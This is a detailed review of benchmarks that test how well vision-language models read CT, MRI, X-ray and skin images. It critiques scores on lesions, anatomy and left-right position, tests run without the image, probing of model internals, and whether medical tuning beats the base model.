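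Organ scores are much lower here than the region scores on RadImageNet-VQA. The questions are more specific, covering 38 organs and tissues instead of eight regions, and some require the model to locate an organ or detect that one has been digitally removed. A model can therefore recognize that a slice shows the abdomen but fail to identify the pancreas. The 2024 organ category mostly tested the easier skill of recognizing the region, such as the chest or abdomen.

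Both models did better on diagnosis than on lesions. Zhou and colleagues call this "overdiagnosis without understanding" and suggest that it comes from training on reports that state a diagnosis but not the steps leading to it. They point to OpenAI's o3, which scored 52% on CT diagnosis but 19% on a task in which they had digitally erased a lesion from a CT image.

Their explanation may be right, but the two levels are not well matched. The lesion score includes a task no radiologist has to perform, noticing an erased lesion, and this lowers the score. The diagnosis questions also use different images, and a model may be able to rule out some of the 17 possible diagnoses from the body part alone. A fairer test would have the model locate the lesion and name the disease in the same image.

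### Questions that contain a hint

*Med-R²* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) groups 110,406 questions about CT and MRI images into a similar order of stages, from image quality to anatomy, lesions and clinical reports. Each task has two or three versions. The positive version includes a helpful cue, such as a correct suggestion or a box around the right area, the negative version includes a misleading cue, and the neutral version includes only a vague one. The accuracy for each stage is an average over these versions, so it does not show how well a model answers ordinary questions.

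| Stage | Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | MedGemma-4B (medically tuned) | Hulu-Med-14B (medically tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 53.3 | 24.2 | 47.4 |
| Anatomy | 63.3 | 36.4 | 68.1 |
| Lesions | 52.0 | 32.5 | 68.6 |
| Several stages in one prompt | 75.3 | 45.3 | 63.1 |
| Average | 61.0 | 34.6 | 61.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B leads MedGemma-4B by 26.4 points, but lesions contribute only 4.9 of these, the least of the four rows. MedGemma is also half the size and has a different base model. Hulu-Med has the highest lesion score of all 14 models tested, so the results don't show that medical tuning hurts. But Hulu-Med and Med-R² both come from Zhejiang University, and Ma and colleagues built the benchmark from public datasets, so Hulu-Med may have trained on some of the same images.

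Averaged over the 14 models in Ma and colleagues' study, accuracy is 51% on image quality, 59% on anatomy and 52% on lesions, which is not the steady decline from one stage to the next that they describe. Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest when it answered questions from several stages in one prompt, which is supposed to be harder. One question may reveal part of the answer to another. Zhou and colleagues also found that models did best when they received all the questions together.

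Newer and larger models did not do better on lesions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.1%, Qwen3-VL-8B 52.0%, and Qwen3-VL-235B 51.3%. But Qwen3-VL-8B beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by about 12 points on anatomy.

The scores for each version show how much the cues matter:

| Lesion task | Cue | Qwen3-VL-8B | MedGemma-4B | Hulu-Med-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an abnormality | Helpful | 75.6 | 45.2 | 96.1 |
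| | Vague | 76.4 | 32.8 | 92.9 |
| | Misleading | 25.3 | 22.9 | 65.7 |
| Recognising the lesion | Helpful | 86.1 | 41.2 | 87.8 |
| | Vague | 51.3 | 32.7 | 60.2 |
| | Misleading | 35.2 | 28.9 | 27.9 |
| Choosing the box around the lesion | Helpful | 33.9 | 39.7 | 68.9 |
| | Misleading | 31.8 | 16.4 | 48.9 |

When the cue was vague, Qwen3-VL-8B recognised about half of the lesions. A helpful cue raised this to 86%, and a misleading one lowered it to 35%. Its accuracy at detecting an abnormality fell by 51 points when the cue was misleading. Even with a helpful cue, the general models scored only between 29% and 37% at choosing the right box. The tables give no chance levels, so the lowest scores, including most of MedGemma's, are hard to interpret.

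Wording alone can also make a model appear unable to see a finding. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests whether models choose an answer that denies a finding, such as "No X", when the finding is present. On direct questions about findings in CheXpert's chest X-rays, MedGemma scored 31.5% and Qwen2.5-VL 30.2%. In one audit, a simple rule that replaced certain "No X" answers with the matching "X" raised accuracy from 29.6% to 79.3%. The models in that audit may have detected more findings than their scores suggest, but a rule that mostly turns denials into findings will also raise accuracy when nearly all the right answers are findings.

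### Left, right and usual anatomy

The patient's left appears on the viewer's right, so a question about left and right can have opposite answers depending on whose left it means. A model can also answer some position questions correctly without using the scan, because the liver, for example, lies to the right of the stomach in nearly everyone. A model that relied on this would be wrong about the rare patient whose organs are reversed, or one in whom a tumour has pushed them out of place.

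In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped and rotated abdominal CT slices so that models could not rely on usual anatomy. They asked questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?", where the correct answer depended on the organs' positions in the image as shown. Half of the correct answers were yes, so chance was 50%, and GPT-4o and three open general models all scored around that level.

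The researchers then marked the left-right answers a second time, according to where the organs normally lie in the body:

| Model | Correct on the screen | Correct by usual anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 75.7 |
| Pixtral-12B | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.2-11B | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 49.0 | 49.3 |

GPT-4o often gave the answer that fits usual anatomy, despite instructions to use the image. The open models did this much less often, so reliance on usual anatomy explains only a small part of their failure.

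The models scored about 50% both overall and on left-right questions, so they must have scored about 50% on above-below questions too. Confusion about whose left the question means can't explain the above-below score, because "above" and "below" refer only to the screen in this test. It could affect answers to left-right questions, where a radiologist might want the anatomical answer because the liver stays on the patient's right however the image is turned.

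Pixtral seems able to compare two positions. It scored over 75% when Wolf and colleagues put coloured dots on the organs and asked only about the dots, but 55% when they kept the dots and put the organs' names back in the question. Llama 3.2 and Janus-Pro had trouble even with dots on a blank white image, so their difficulty is not specific to medicine.

Medical tuning has not solved this problem either. In *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification in CT Scans*, Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2026) tested the medically tuned MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 938 of these questions. MedGemma scored 51.8% and Qwen2-VL 51.6%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. MedGemma's F1 was 67.2, close to the 66.7 a model would get by always answering yes to a balanced set of questions. Gemma 3 had scored 50.9% on the original benchmark.

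Abel and colleagues then split the task into steps. One component turned the question into a relation, such as "liver, left of, spleen". A separate detector then found the two organs, and a program compared their coordinates. Accuracy rose to 94.1% with Qwen2-VL as the controlling model and 91.6% with MedGemma. The detector had trained on slices from the same benchmark, though from different patients, so comparing these results with those of zero-shot models isn't fair. They do show that the slices contain enough information to answer the questions. The Qwen2-VL system made 55 errors, 40 of them because the detector missed an organ or located it inaccurately.

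In *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) obtained higher scores on multiple-choice questions about directions in CT scans. They gave models that accept only 2D images three slices through the structure in question. They also discarded questions that at least two of three language models could answer without the scan. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34.8%, MedGemma-4B 54.7% and LLaVA-Med 73.8%, compared with 25% for chance.

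This ranking probably doesn't reflect skill at reading scans. LLaVA-Med came first here but had the lowest multiple-choice scores of the ten open models on RadImageNet-VQA. Qwen3-VL-4B beat the 8-billion-parameter version by 20 points. HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 1.3%, far below chance, which suggests that most of its replies were not in a form that earned credit. A preference for certain answer letters could also affect the ranking if the right answers are unevenly spread among the letters. Most of the models scored above chance, but the test gives little basis for choosing between them.

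Some left-right errors are easy to reduce. In *MedGround* (2026), a model checked whether descriptions matched marked areas on chest X-rays. Reminding it that left and right are reversed on the screen raised the share it accepted from 89.0% to 97.2%. This doesn't necessarily mean the model became more accurate, because the reminder could also have led it to accept more wrong descriptions.

These tests mostly concern healthy organs, whose usual arrangement a model can learn. *SPARC-Rad* (Tripathi, Seker and colleagues, 2026) also covers normal anatomy, along with medical devices, in 300 questions in which radiology trainees ask, for example, which structure an arrow marks. Locating a lesion should be harder because it can appear almost anywhere in an organ, as the low scores for choosing the right box in Med-R² suggest.

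### Which categories are close to solved

The table gives the open models' median zero-shot score in each test, except in the last row, which gives the range. The rows use different questions and scoring rules, so each score is best compared with the chance level beside it.

| Question type | Test and answer format | Typical score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of scan, body part and view | DrVD-Bench, multiple choice | 69 | 29 |
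| Body region | RadImageNet-VQA, multiple choice | 89 | 25 |
| Abnormal or not | RadImageNet-VQA, yes/no | 57 | 50 (72 for always "abnormal") |
| Lesion | DrVD-Bench, multiple choice | 44 | 25 |
| Pathology | RadImageNet-VQA, multiple choice | 34 | 25 |
| Pathology | RadImageNet-VQA, free text | 13 | near 0 |
| Direction between structures | Trinh and colleagues, multiple choice | 45 | 25 |
| Relative position on turned slices | Wolf and colleagues' questions, yes/no | 49–52 | 50 |

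Open models now make few mistakes in identifying broad body regions. The same is probably true of the kind of scan, at least for distinctions such as CT versus X-ray, but the evidence is less direct because DrVD-Bench's main scores combine modality with body part and view. Identifying a particular organ within a region is still much harder.

Open models cannot yet reliably name the disease or judge position. In Med-R², neither a newer nor a larger Qwen model did better on lesion questions, which is a reason to doubt that general progress alone will soon solve these problems. But most of the models tested are small, and the newest date from early 2026, so stronger open models may do better.

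Detecting an abnormality is an intermediate case. Without fine-tuning, models do no better on RadImageNet-VQA than always giving the same answer, but both general models and the medical one reached at least 86% after fine-tuning. The slices evidently contain enough information for a yes or no answer, and ordinary open models can learn to use it with enough labelled scans.

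## Whether the answers reflect what the model sees

A model can answer a question about a scan correctly without using the scan, because the wording of the question, the answer options and ordinary medical knowledge can all point to the right answer. It may also answer wrongly even though its vision encoder registered the finding, because the language part failed to use it. For these reasons, the third view holds that the usual accuracy scores can't show how well a model reads scans.

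### Running a test without the image

The usual check on right answers is a text-only test. A researcher runs the benchmark normally and records the accuracy, F. They then send the same questions, options and instructions without the image, or with a blank one, and record the accuracy T under the same scoring rule. If T is close to the chance level c, the text gave nothing away. If T is higher, the share of above-chance accuracy that survives without the image is

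(T − c) / (F − c)

A high T means that the text carried information about the answer, or that the model had memorised the question during training. The model may still have used the image when it had one, just as a radiologist who can guess a diagnosis from the symptoms will still look at the scan.

The difference F − T can also mislead. If the image corrects 15% of a model's answers and makes another 15% wrong, F and T are equal even though the image changed 30% of the answers. Only comparing the answers question by question would reveal this.

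*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four proprietary models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without any images, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer that way. These percentages are accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, with no allowance for chance, so they exaggerate the problem. For example, the VQA-RAD test used 430 yes/no questions, so a model that scored 75% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep two-thirds of its accuracy.

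The paper's counts allow a correction for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option exam questions with images:

| Model | With images | Without images | Accuracy kept | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49% | 31% |

That is still a lot of accuracy to get from text on a test of image understanding, but the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, depended on the images most. It gained 39.9 points from them, more than it scored without them. Asadi and colleagues write that no model did this, so the counts may come from a separate run.

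Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking for its best guess lowered its accuracy in most question categories. Without that warning, models usually described a nonexistent image and reasoned from the description. Researchers who tell a model to guess will therefore tend to underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, which can't accept images, on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that training on a benchmark's questions can produce a top score with no ability to read an X-ray, which is a serious problem for any medically tuned model that trained on SLAKE or VQA-RAD. It doesn't show that X-rays are useless for answering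 the questions, because the radiologists hadn't practiced on the training questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1% on the rest. However, with three models and five options, random guessing alone would remove 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The rule also keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image, which puts a model that combines text and image at a disadvantage. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% after the deletions, below chance. The cleaned scores may help to rank the models, which is all the researchers recommend them for, but they do not estimate how well a model reads images.

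### Questions that need the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, used a stricter set. From a benchmark based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they picked 175 five-option questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Some of them ask only for the diagnosis. They then changed the options in several ways. These are GPT-5's scores:

| Version of the questions | With image | Without image |
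|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Options in a new order | 70.9 | 32.0 |
| All four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9 | 20.0 |

Without the image, GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right, well above the 35 expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to chance without the original wrong options (last row), which suggests that the original set of options had helped. Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, which can reveal the answer. A model could also recognise the options from a question it had memorised.

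When the model was given the image, irrelevant options made the questions much easier because it could rule them out. Its score on disease questions therefore depends heavily on which other diseases are listed as options. RadImageNet-VQA is harder partly because its wrong options come from the same body region as the correct answer.

Gu and colleagues also swapped the images in 40 questions for ones that matched an originally wrong option. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign of shallow associations between images and answers, but GPT-5 still seems to have used the images to some extent, since a model that ignored them would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero.

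The 51.7% therefore shows that GPT-5 used the image in about half or more of these cases. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder.

A low text-only score can also result from refusals to answer. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below chance, when given the 175 questions without the image, because it usually refused.

Most of this evidence concerns proprietary models. The one open model in the study, DeepSeek-VL2, scored 33.2% on the full journal benchmark with images and 25.3% without them. On RadImageNet-VQA's multiple-choice questions, models' accuracy fell to chance without the images, so whether a model can use shortcuts depends at least as much on the benchmark as on the model.

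### Cancer scans from one hospital

Private records should at least rule out memorised questions. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Report-Derived Oncology VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, worked with scans and reports of cancer patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions from the radiologists' reports. The tested models got the question and one slice of the scan, but not the report. The researchers then reran 2,000 questions of each kind with a blank image:

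| Scan | Chance level | GPT-5, scan | GPT-5, blank | MedGemma-27B, scan | MedGemma-27B, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT | 31.5 | 40.6 | 15.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| Liver MRI | 32.4 | 41.5 | 22.9 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| Lung CT | 31.3 | 66.2 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 44.0 |
| Brain MRI | 25.0 | 66.1 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 39.4 |

On lung CT, GPT-5 scored 2.6 points higher without the scan. That difference is about as large as the margin of error, so the safer conclusion is that the scan didn't help. Liu and colleagues call GPT-5 the leading closed model, although Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on these questions. They didn't run a blank-image test on Claude.

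They suspect that GPT-5's training included a lot of public chest CT material. A model could also do well by giving common answers, such as always denying fluid around the lungs if most patients have none. The score from always giving the most common answer would help to test this, but the paper gives only the score from random guessing. The language model that wrote the wrong options may also have left hints in them.

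MedGemma's scores are the clearest evidence that answering the liver CT questions required the image. It scored near chance with a blank image and 30 points higher with the scan. GPT-5 gained 25 points, but its score with a blank image was half the chance level, so most of the gain only brought it up to chance. It may have favoured answers such as "normal", although all the patients had cancer. On liver MRI, the scan made no difference to MedGemma's score, although the paper's text says both models depended on it.

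Questions about whether a lesion was present were among the easiest for all six models, and questions about its size were among the hardest. The blank-image results are not broken down by question type, so some of the high scores on presence could come from the text rather than the image. This is a particular risk for abnormality questions because one answer is often much more common than the other.

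### Looking for the answer inside the model

For wrong answers, researchers use probing, the method behind the simple classifiers that Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained on models' internal numbers. The classifier takes h, the list of numbers that one of the model's layers has computed for the last token of the input, and turns it into a prediction:

p = softmax(W · h + b)

Here W and b are numbers that the classifier learns, and softmax turns its scores for the options into probabilities. The model itself doesn't change. If the classifier answers new questions more accurately than the model does, the model may have computed something useful that its replies leave out.

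For two general models, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained the classifier, or probe, with blank images and with images from other questions:

| Source of the answer | Llama 3.2-11B, SLAKE | Llama 3.2-11B, VQA-RAD | Qwen3-VL-8B, SLAKE | Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's written reply | 69.9 | 68.1 | 76.6 | 69.6 |
| Option the model rates most probable | 72.8 | 72.1 | 77.3 | 72.4 |
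| Probe | 82.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
| Probe, blank images | 67.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| Probe, wrong images | 66.5 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 |

They conclude that the main obstacle is getting answers out of the models, rather than a lack of information in them. Picking the most probable option recovers 1 to 4 points, so awkward replies explain a little of the gap. But a probe also learns a benchmark's common answers and which question wordings tend to go with "yes". On VQA-RAD, the probe with blank images does about as well as the models' replies with real ones. The fair measure of visual information is the difference between the probe's scores with real and blank images. This is 15 to 16 points on SLAKE and 7 to 8 on VQA-RAD, where the test has only 263 questions.

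Training the probe on one benchmark and testing it on another gives a harder test. These are the scores on SLAKE of two small general models:

| Source of the answer | InternVL3-1B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's written reply | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| Probe trained on SLAKE | 83.1 | 84.1 |
| Probe trained on VQA-RAD | 75.2 | 71.3 |
| Probe trained on PathVQA (pathology) | 57.4 | 56.6 |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the collapse in the last row to visual patterns specific to pathology, which may be right. But the probe also loses its whole advantage when it moves from one radiology benchmark to the other, so much of the advantage probably comes from learning the benchmark. It can't all come from there, because the probe still scored higher than the written replies after the researchers fine-tuned two models on the benchmarks themselves, averaging 84.7% against 79.5% on SLAKE.

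Their comparison of 14 general models with medically tuned versions is hard to interpret because the main table and the appendix disagree. Gemma 3 4B is 4.9 points ahead of MedGemma-4B in the table, but in the appendix MedGemma is ahead from the early layers onward. Other pairs show the same discrepancy, so the signs in the table are probably reversed. Either way, one group is ahead in eight pairs and the other in six, with no consistent benefit from medical tuning.

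The probing results are not split by question category, but in a review of 300 replies, probing helped most with simple visual questions, such as identifying the modality or whether an organ was present. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the models have unused information about disease or position.

### An encoder that outperforms its model

The last token's numbers mix image and text, so they can't isolate the information from the encoder alone. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma-4B's encoder, MedSigLIP, separately. Like CLIP, MedSigLIP can classify a photograph without further training by picking the disease name that best fits the image. On four skin-photograph datasets, it scored 7.7 to 13.2 points higher than the full MedGemma, or 10.3 on average, when both used the same list of names and no labelled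 examples.

This comparison is less confounded than a probe because the encoder could not learn the test's common answers from labelled examples. Information about skin disease evidently reached the encoder's output but was lost before the model answered. The encoder was still far from reliable, scoring 28% on a collection of 20 diseases.

For radiology, Wang and colleagues trained a probe on the encoder's output with eight labelled images per class. On chest X-rays with five classes, the probe scored 59.3%, against 36.1% for MedGemma's own answers. On naming 11 organs in abdominal CT, it scored 71.5% against 21.4%. These gaps partly reflect the labelled examples, which MedGemma did not have. With one labelled X-ray per class, the probe scored only 24.6%. But the 88 labelled CT images are too few to teach a simple classifier much anatomy, so the encoder must already have separated the organs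 fairly well.

Asking MedGemma to describe the skin before choosing a diagnosis raised accuracy on all five collections tested, in one case from 16.7% to 24.8%. The image and the encoder stayed the same, as they did when Yan and colleagues had models describe ProbMed's images first. The image's share of attention, the weight the model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one, also rose, from 2.9% to 4.0%. But a description consists mostly of words about the image, so average attention to the image could rise even if the final diagnosis depended on the image no more than before.

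The researchers also covered the lesion in 200 photographs. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them, usually a common skin cancer. When it described the photograph first, that share fell to 28%. The researchers' standard prompt lists only diseases, with no "cannot tell" option. If they used that prompt here, some of the diagnoses came from the model following instructions.

Fine-tuning MedGemma on one skin disease collection raised its accuracy there from 16.7% to 47.3%, but lowered its accuracy on VQA-RAD from 70.9% to 65.9% on closed questions and from 37.5% to 22.5% on open ones. The share of reference words that appeared in its replies fell from 50% to 27%. Fine-tuning had trained the model to reply with the name of a skin disease, so shorter or badly worded replies may account for part of the loss on open questions. They are less likely to account for the loss on closed questions,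 where the model gave about 13 fewer correct answers.

### Looking in the wrong place

An encoder can register a lesion and the language part can still draw mostly on other patches of the image. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, tested this with about 28,000 questions, each tied to a box around an organ or lesion. Three doctors helped to write and check them. For eight medically tuned models, the researchers measured how much attention went from the end of the question to each patch, and computed

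attention ratio = share of attention inside the box / share of the image that the box covers

A ratio of 1 means the model gives the box no more weight than the rest of the image. All eight models matched the boxes less well on medical images than on everyday photographs. The general model LLaVA-1.5 and a model with an encoder trained on biomedical images both showed this weakness.

Attention is only indirect evidence, because a model can attend to a patch without using it in the answer. The researchers therefore blocked the question's access to some patches at one layer of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. They chose patches that had received little attention from the 20 attention heads best at finding objects in everyday photographs. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.2% on VQA-RAD and from 74.2% to 80.2% on the X-rays in OmniMedVQA, but only from 76.5% to 76.9% on SLAKE. The change added no medical knowledge,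 so some of the model's earlier errors must have come from how it used the image. Blocking the same number of random patches would show whether the location of the patches matters.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, cropped SLAKE images to the correct box for 589 questions about organs, abnormality, position and size. Accuracy on closed questions fell for all four proprietary models tested, by between 0.9 points (GPT-5.1) and 18.0 points (GPT-5.5). This suggests that failure to focus on the right region is not the main problem.

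The drop is unsurprising for position questions, because a crop of the liver no longer shows which side of the body it is on. Abnormality questions can suffer too, because a radiologist often judges one lung by comparing it with the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not limited by difficulty finding the right region, but cropping also removes context and changes the scale of the image. Marking the region on the full image would be a fairer test. Chen and colleagues do not report the four categories separately, so position questions may account for much of the drop.

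They also asked models to draw boxes around structures in 418 SLAKE queries. They scored the boxes with the same overlap measure as MedGemma's chest X-ray boxes, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A box fixed in the centre of every image scores 0.10. GPT-5.5 scored 0.24, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 0.11, Lingshu-7B 0.07 and MedGemma-4B 0.05. The open models, medically tuned or not, were therefore at best barely better than the fixed box. Small structures were the hardest. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.26 on the largest quarter of targets and 0.01 on the smallest quarter.

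Some of the wrong boxes still followed a pattern. On 56 queries that named a side, such as "left kidney", GPT-5.1 put the box on the wrong half of the image 75% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model probably took "left" to mean the screen's left rather than the patient's. GPT-5.5 never made this mistake. GPT-5.1 may have located the kidneys correctly and confused the sides, or it may have followed the word "left" without locating anything.

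The fine-tuning results show how little answers and locations have to do with each other. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the training questions of SLAKE and VQA-RAD, with or without examples of boxes:

| Training | SLAKE, open | SLAKE, closed | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 64.6 | 0.11 |
| Answers only | 80.0 | 77.1 | no boxes |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | 80.3 | 79.7 | 0.02 |
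| Answers and correct boxes | 83.0 | 78.4 | 0.39 |

After training on answers alone, the model replied to every request for a box with words such as "Left Lung". Its score on open-ended questions more than doubled on SLAKE but fell from 38.1% to 29.0% on VQA-RAD. Training with correct boxes taught the model to locate structures, with an overlap of 0.36 even on images it had not trained on, but hardly changed its answers. A second answers-only run scored 83.0% and 80.1%, as good as the run with correct boxes. A high SLAKE score is therefore not evidence that a model can locate what it describes.

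### Lost, unused or overridden

A model may answer wrongly because the encoder lost the relevant detail, the language part failed to use it, or the question's wording overrode it. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these causes, but their remedies differ. A lost detail requires a better encoder or a sharper image, while better prompts or further training of the language part might help the model use a detail the encoder kept.

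Testing the encoder on its own is the best way to tell whether it lost the information or the rest of the model failed to use it. If a simple classifier can find the answer in the encoder's output, the encoder kept that information. MedSigLIP passes this test for skin disease, and probably for abdominal organs and broad findings on chest X-rays. Failing the test would be weaker evidence of loss, because the information could be present in a form that a simple classifier can't read. The MediConfusion test, built from pairs of images that encoders tend to confuse, shows that encoders do sometimes lose information.

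A researcher can detect overriding by changing the words while keeping the image the same. Ma and colleagues did this in Med-R², where a misleading cue sharply lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at detecting an abnormality. Because the scan didn't change, the encoder can't explain the drop. Accuracy also fell, from 46.2% to 15.6% on one collection, when Wang and colleagues attached descriptions of skin diseases to the wrong names. That result is harder to interpret, because a model that correctly matched the photograph to its description would also have chosen the wrong name.

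*Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for such failures inside two open models. Using the models' internal activations with the image present, simple classifiers could identify the kind of answer that a model also gives without an image. The results suggest two faults. In the first, the model behaves as though it had visual content that isn't there. In the second, it answers from common patterns in text. Cleaning up the wording of training questions might help with the second fault but probably not the first. The distinction is still tentative because it is based on how well the classifiers worked across three benchmarks.

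For abnormality questions, the evidence mostly suggests that models encode large abnormalities but fail to use that information or let the question's wording override it. None of these studies tested an encoder separately on small lesions, where it would most plausibly lose information.

The evidence on position is less clear. Training with correct boxes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overlap on the smallest quarter of structures from 0.01 to 0.24, so the images contained enough detail to locate many of them. But that training also changed the encoder, so the original encoder may have discarded the detail. Repeating the experiment with the encoder frozen would help settle this. In Wolf and colleagues' test with coloured dots, Pixtral could compare the positions of two marked points but not of two named organs, so its difficulty seems to be connecting an organ's name to a place in the image.

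## Whether medical tuning beats the same base model on unfamiliar images

Comparing a medically tuned model with an unrelated general model mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the base model, as results on the Korean licensing exam showed. A fair test compares the tuned model with its own base, with questions worded to suit each and images neither has trained on.

Question wording can affect the comparison because a tuned model has often learned one particular format. If a researcher uses that format for both models, the base model may lose points for reasons unrelated to the scans. The choice of images can also affect the result. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* reports that MedGemma improved on Gemma 3 on every benchmark tried, but those benchmarks include SLAKE and VQA-RAD, which were not new to MedGemma.

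### Separate prompts and statistical ties

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compares LLaVA-Med with the first version of LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo with OpenFlamingo. The questions were all closed-ended and came from VQA-RAD, SLAKE, the pathology benchmark PathVQA, and five medical subjects in the MMMU exam collection.

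For each model, the researchers tried a default prompt format and ten random ones on a separate set of questions, then used the best format for the test. The formats differed only in details such as capital letters, punctuation and the brackets around the answer letters. To decide whether a medical model and its base model really differed, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. If the middle 95% of the results included zero, they counted a tie.

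| Zero-shot comparison | Tuned model wins | Ties | Tuned model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med and LLaVA | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Med-Flamingo and OpenFlamingo | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Both pairs | 1 (6.3%) | 12 (75.0%) | 3 (18.8%) |

The researchers then repeated the comparison less carefully. They chose the prompt that suited the medical model, used it for both models, and counted any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. The medical models now won ten of the 16 comparisons (62.5%), although the models and test questions were the same. Developers who compare models this way can therefore report a gain from tuning where a fairer test would show none.

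Giving the models three worked examples changed little (one win, 13 ties and two losses). Fine-tuning both models in each pair on the benchmarks' own training questions produced one win, four ties and one loss. Jeong and colleagues suggest that medical tuning adds little because general models have often already trained on articles from PubMed, the main source of medical tuning data.

The large number of ties is weaker evidence against medical tuning than it seems, because ten of the 16 zero-shot comparisons use MMMU subjects with only 25 test questions each. With so few questions, even a lead of five right answers can count as a tie, so those ten would probably have been ties even if tuning had helped moderately. The study also covers only two model pairs, both from 2023, so its method is more useful today than its results.

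### How MMBU tests perception

*MMBU*, which D'Cunha and colleagues posted in June 2026 and updated that autumn, applies the same idea to newer models and many more images. It draws about 78,000 examples from 410 public datasets covering 35 kinds of imaging. The researchers accepted only labels made by people and left out datasets that developers often use to train medical models, such as collections of figures from published papers. This makes the images less familiar than those in SLAKE, but some models may still have trained on them. Some of the images also appear in GMAI-MMBench, an older benchmark.

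The benchmark has four tasks. In the first, the model classifies a whole image. In two others, it classifies a region already marked with either a box or an outline. In the last, detection, it finds a named object. Each task has a closed form, in which the model picks from a list of answers or boxes, and an open form, in which it writes the answer or draws the box itself. A drawn box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, using the measure described earlier, is at least 0.5.

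Testing marked regions separately from detection is useful because an ordinary question about a lesion requires a model both to find the lesion and to identify it. A model may be able to name a mass once someone has drawn a box around it, but be unable to find the mass on its own.

These closed scores for the tuned models and their bases are micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when every reply contains exactly one answer.

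| Model | Whole image | Region in a box | Outlined region | Choosing the right box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random guessing* | 0.199 | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.172 |
| **Gemma 3 4B (base)** | 0.296 | 0.183 | 0.323 | 0.083 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.317 | 0.240 | 0.402 | 0.076 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.278 | 0.204 | 0.322 | 0.071 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base)** | 0.249 | 0.184 | 0.289 | 0.029 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.170 | 0.012 |
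| OctoMed-7B | 0.351 | 0.210 | 0.258 | 0.033 |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-32B (base)** | 0.320 | 0.213 | 0.267 | 0.092 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.333 | 0.213 | 0.311 | 0.067 |
| **LLaVA-1.5-7B (base)** | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.331 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.157 | 0.123 | 0.250 | 0.033 |

D'Cunha and colleagues also compared each tuned model with its base question by question on closed classification. A tie here means that both models were right or both were wrong, unlike a statistical tie in Jeong and colleagues' study. MedGemma-4B won 18.7% of the questions and lost 13.4%, a net gain of 5.3 points. OctoMed-7B gained 5.6 points (15.5% won, 9.9% lost), and Lingshu-32B gained 1.4 points (13.8% won, 12.4% lost). These were the strongest results, and only about half of the tuned models beat their bases.

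MedGemma-4B improved most on marked regions. It scored 0.402 on outlined regions, the best of any open model and close to Anthropic's Opus-5 at 0.418. It did no better than Gemma 3 at choosing the right box. Tuning seems to have helped it name what is in a region but not find the region. OctoMed gained mainly on whole images, and it scored 0.031 lower than its base model on outlined regions.

LLaVA-Med scores well below LLaVA on all three closed classification tasks, although the two models are not closely matched. Lingshu-7B also scores far below its base model, and below chance on every task. The scoring program marks a reply wrong if it can't find a valid option in it, so Lingshu-7B may often have replied in a form the program couldn't read.

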